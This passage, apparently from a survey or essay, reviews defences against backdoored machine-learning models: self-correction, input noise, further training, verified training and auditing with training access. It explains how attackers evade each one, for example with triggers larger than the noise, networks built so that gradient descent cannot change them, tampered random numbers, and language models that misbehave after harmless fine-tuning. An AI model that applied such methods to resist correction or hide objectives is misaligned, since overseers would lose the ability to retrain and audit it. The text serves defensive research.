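Self-correction needs a formula that computes the right answer at one input from the right answers at other, random inputs. Parities and polynomials have such formulas, but nobody knows one for photographs or text. For functions with no structure, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that querying the supplied model is hardly more useful than collecting a similar number of labelled examples. They also cite a 2009 result by Vitaly Feldman, which implies that no such method can be much more efficient than learning from scratch if it has to work for every distribution of inputs. They leave open whether broader classes of real data have suitable formulas, and whether reading the weights would help.

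Related work since then supports the idea of doing extra computation on each input. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) constructs a task on which a defender who keeps computing after seeing the input is provably safer than one who publishes a fixed model. An attacker with about √K examples can defeat any fixed model trained on about K examples. But a defender who uses about √K further examples after the attack arrives can withstand attackers with about K examples. The task is artificial, the proof relies on several cryptographic assumptions, and the attacks are inputs crafted against an honestly trained model, not backdoors.

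Self-correction also preserves anything the model does on most inputs. Suppose a linear credit-scoring model has learned to add ten points for customers of one shop. The model is still exactly linear, so self-correction returns the biased scores. Comparing them with trusted scores would reveal the bias, and re-estimating the weights from trusted data would remove it. Someone worried about a hidden objective in a language model often has no trusted answers to compare with.

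### Adding noise to the input

A more widely applicable defence is to run the model on several slightly altered copies of the input and average the results. If a loan applicant's trigger is in the last two digits of the requested amount, the bank could add a random few hundred dollars before each run. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) prove that, with noise of size σ, two inputs much closer together than σ get nearly the same averaged output, even if someone built the model maliciously. This takes only a constant number of runs. The averaged answers become less accurate as σ grows, and stay close to the truth only if the true labels change smoothly from one input to the next.

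The defence fails if the trigger is larger than the noise. An attacker who knows the noise level σ can choose a larger trigger, or use an error-correcting code so that the signature in a triggered input survives the noise. In the extreme case, noise strong enough to disable the backdoor would also make the model useless on clean inputs.

An attacker who targets one input can also corrupt the inputs near it. About 80 million strings lie within five flips of a given 100-bit string, but they make up less than one in 10²² of all strings. A network could mislabel all of them without any measurable loss of accuracy, and averaging its outputs over them would return the attacker's answer. Self-correction avoids this because it spreads its queries over all possible strings.

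Noise would do little against an objective that shows on ordinary inputs, because the altered copies are ordinary inputs too.

### Training the model further

A user could also train the delivered model a little more on trusted data to try to disrupt the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this can fail completely. They show how to convert any network into one that computes the same function but has a gradient of zero for every loss function, so gradient descent never changes its weights. The new network has one more layer and is larger only by a constant factor.

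The conversion builds error correction into the weights. In a simplified example, a network stores the number 5 in three places and always uses the middle value. Changing any one copy to 5.1 or 4.9 leaves the middle value at 5. The gradient measures the effect of each weight separately, so it is zero for all three, even though changing two copies together could change the result.

A user would probably notice that training had no effect on such a network. The signature backdoor could be harder to notice. Most natural versions of it also survive gradient descent, but only the signature-checking part has to stay fixed, so the rest of the network could keep learning.

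There is less evidence about backdoors that are hidden from someone who reads the weights. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) presents working code for the backdoor in cosine networks, but no tests of further training or input noise. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues planted backdoors in pretrained image classifiers and proved them undetectable if sparse PCA is hard. Further training weakened these backdoors only in some cases, and the researchers consider it unreliable as the only defence. They argue for more research on neutralising backdoors without finding them.

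Further training can even do harm. Bakman and colleagues built language models that behaved well until someone updated them on harmless examples.

This approach is more likely to work against an objective that arose in ordinary training. Nobody has designed the network to resist correction, and gradient descent can act on unwanted behaviour that appears on ordinary inputs. But the user has to recognise the behaviour as unwanted, and training may only suppress it, as it did with Korean in Lee and colleagues' bilingual model.

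### Verifying how the model was trained

Users can also try to prevent tampering in the first place. In verified training, the trainer supplies a proof that it ran an agreed algorithm on agreed data, and the user can check this proof with much less work than the training itself takes. But the trainer could still tamper with the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest three ways to secure them:

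- The user supplies them along with the data.
- The trainer proves that it sampled them correctly.
- Several servers generate them together, using a protocol that works as long as at least one server is honest.

In a simple protocol of the last kind, each server commits to a secret random string before seeing the other servers' strings. The servers then reveal their strings and add them modulo 2. If at least one string is truly random and independent of the rest, the sum is too.

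Testing the random numbers cannot replace controlling their source, because the tampered numbers pass every efficient test if the cryptographic assumption holds. *One RNG to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that machine learning frameworks generate random numbers in different ways and have no common policy for choosing seeds. The paper presents RNGGuard, a tool that enforces such policies. RNGGuard slows programs moderately when it works by analyzing source code, and considerably when it includes randomness tests.

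Supplying the randomness would also protect the user against the backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues, which needs first-layer weights built around a secret string. If the user supplies those weights, the trainer would have to find a secret string that fits them, which is infeasible under the same lattice assumption that protects the backdoor.

A trainer could also manipulate the random order in which the learner sees its examples. *zkUnlearner* (2025), a paper on proving that a model has forgotten certain data, uses publicly verifiable randomness to choose the training batches. This leaves a dishonest trainer far fewer batches to choose from when forging a training record.

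Verified training takes considerably more work than training alone, because the trainer must also produce the proof. It also assumes that the user can specify the whole procedure. A bank that lacks only computers could do this, but one that hires a firm for its expertise may have to let the firm choose the architecture, the starting weights or the data. The proof doesn't show that those choices were honest. It also doesn't help if honest training produces an objective that nobody wanted, because the trainer did follow the agreed procedure.

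### What training access restores

An auditor with training access may be able to recover the secret behind a backdoor. The original key would be enough to defeat the obfuscated programs of Christiano and colleagues, so the audit's success depends on whether the training materials contain equivalent information.

In a poisoning attack, a common way to install a backdoor, the attacker adds examples to the training data and labels them according to a secret rule that decides which inputs count as triggers. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that if this rule affects training only through the labels, the attacker can't prevent a defender from learning it too. If the attacker's training run produces a model that recognises triggers, a defender with as many labelled examples can repeat the run and get an equally good recogniser. Training therefore can't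 install a rule that is too hard for any efficient defender to learn.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters. When the secret was a single position in the input, the attack and the defender's reconstruction improved together as the number of examples grew. When the secret was a random key, so that finding it amounted to solving a problem related to learning with errors (LWE), neither did better than chance.

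The defender needs a representative set of inputs, labelled to show which ones are triggers. The poisoned training data contain such examples, but an auditor may still have to identify them. The result doesn't apply to an attacker who tampers with the random numbers or writes the weights directly, because the secret then never passes through the labels.

An objective that arose by itself may have no key or secret rule to recover. If the objective shows on ordinary inputs, the auditor would have plenty of examples to train a recogniser on, but someone would first have to notice that those examples had something in common.
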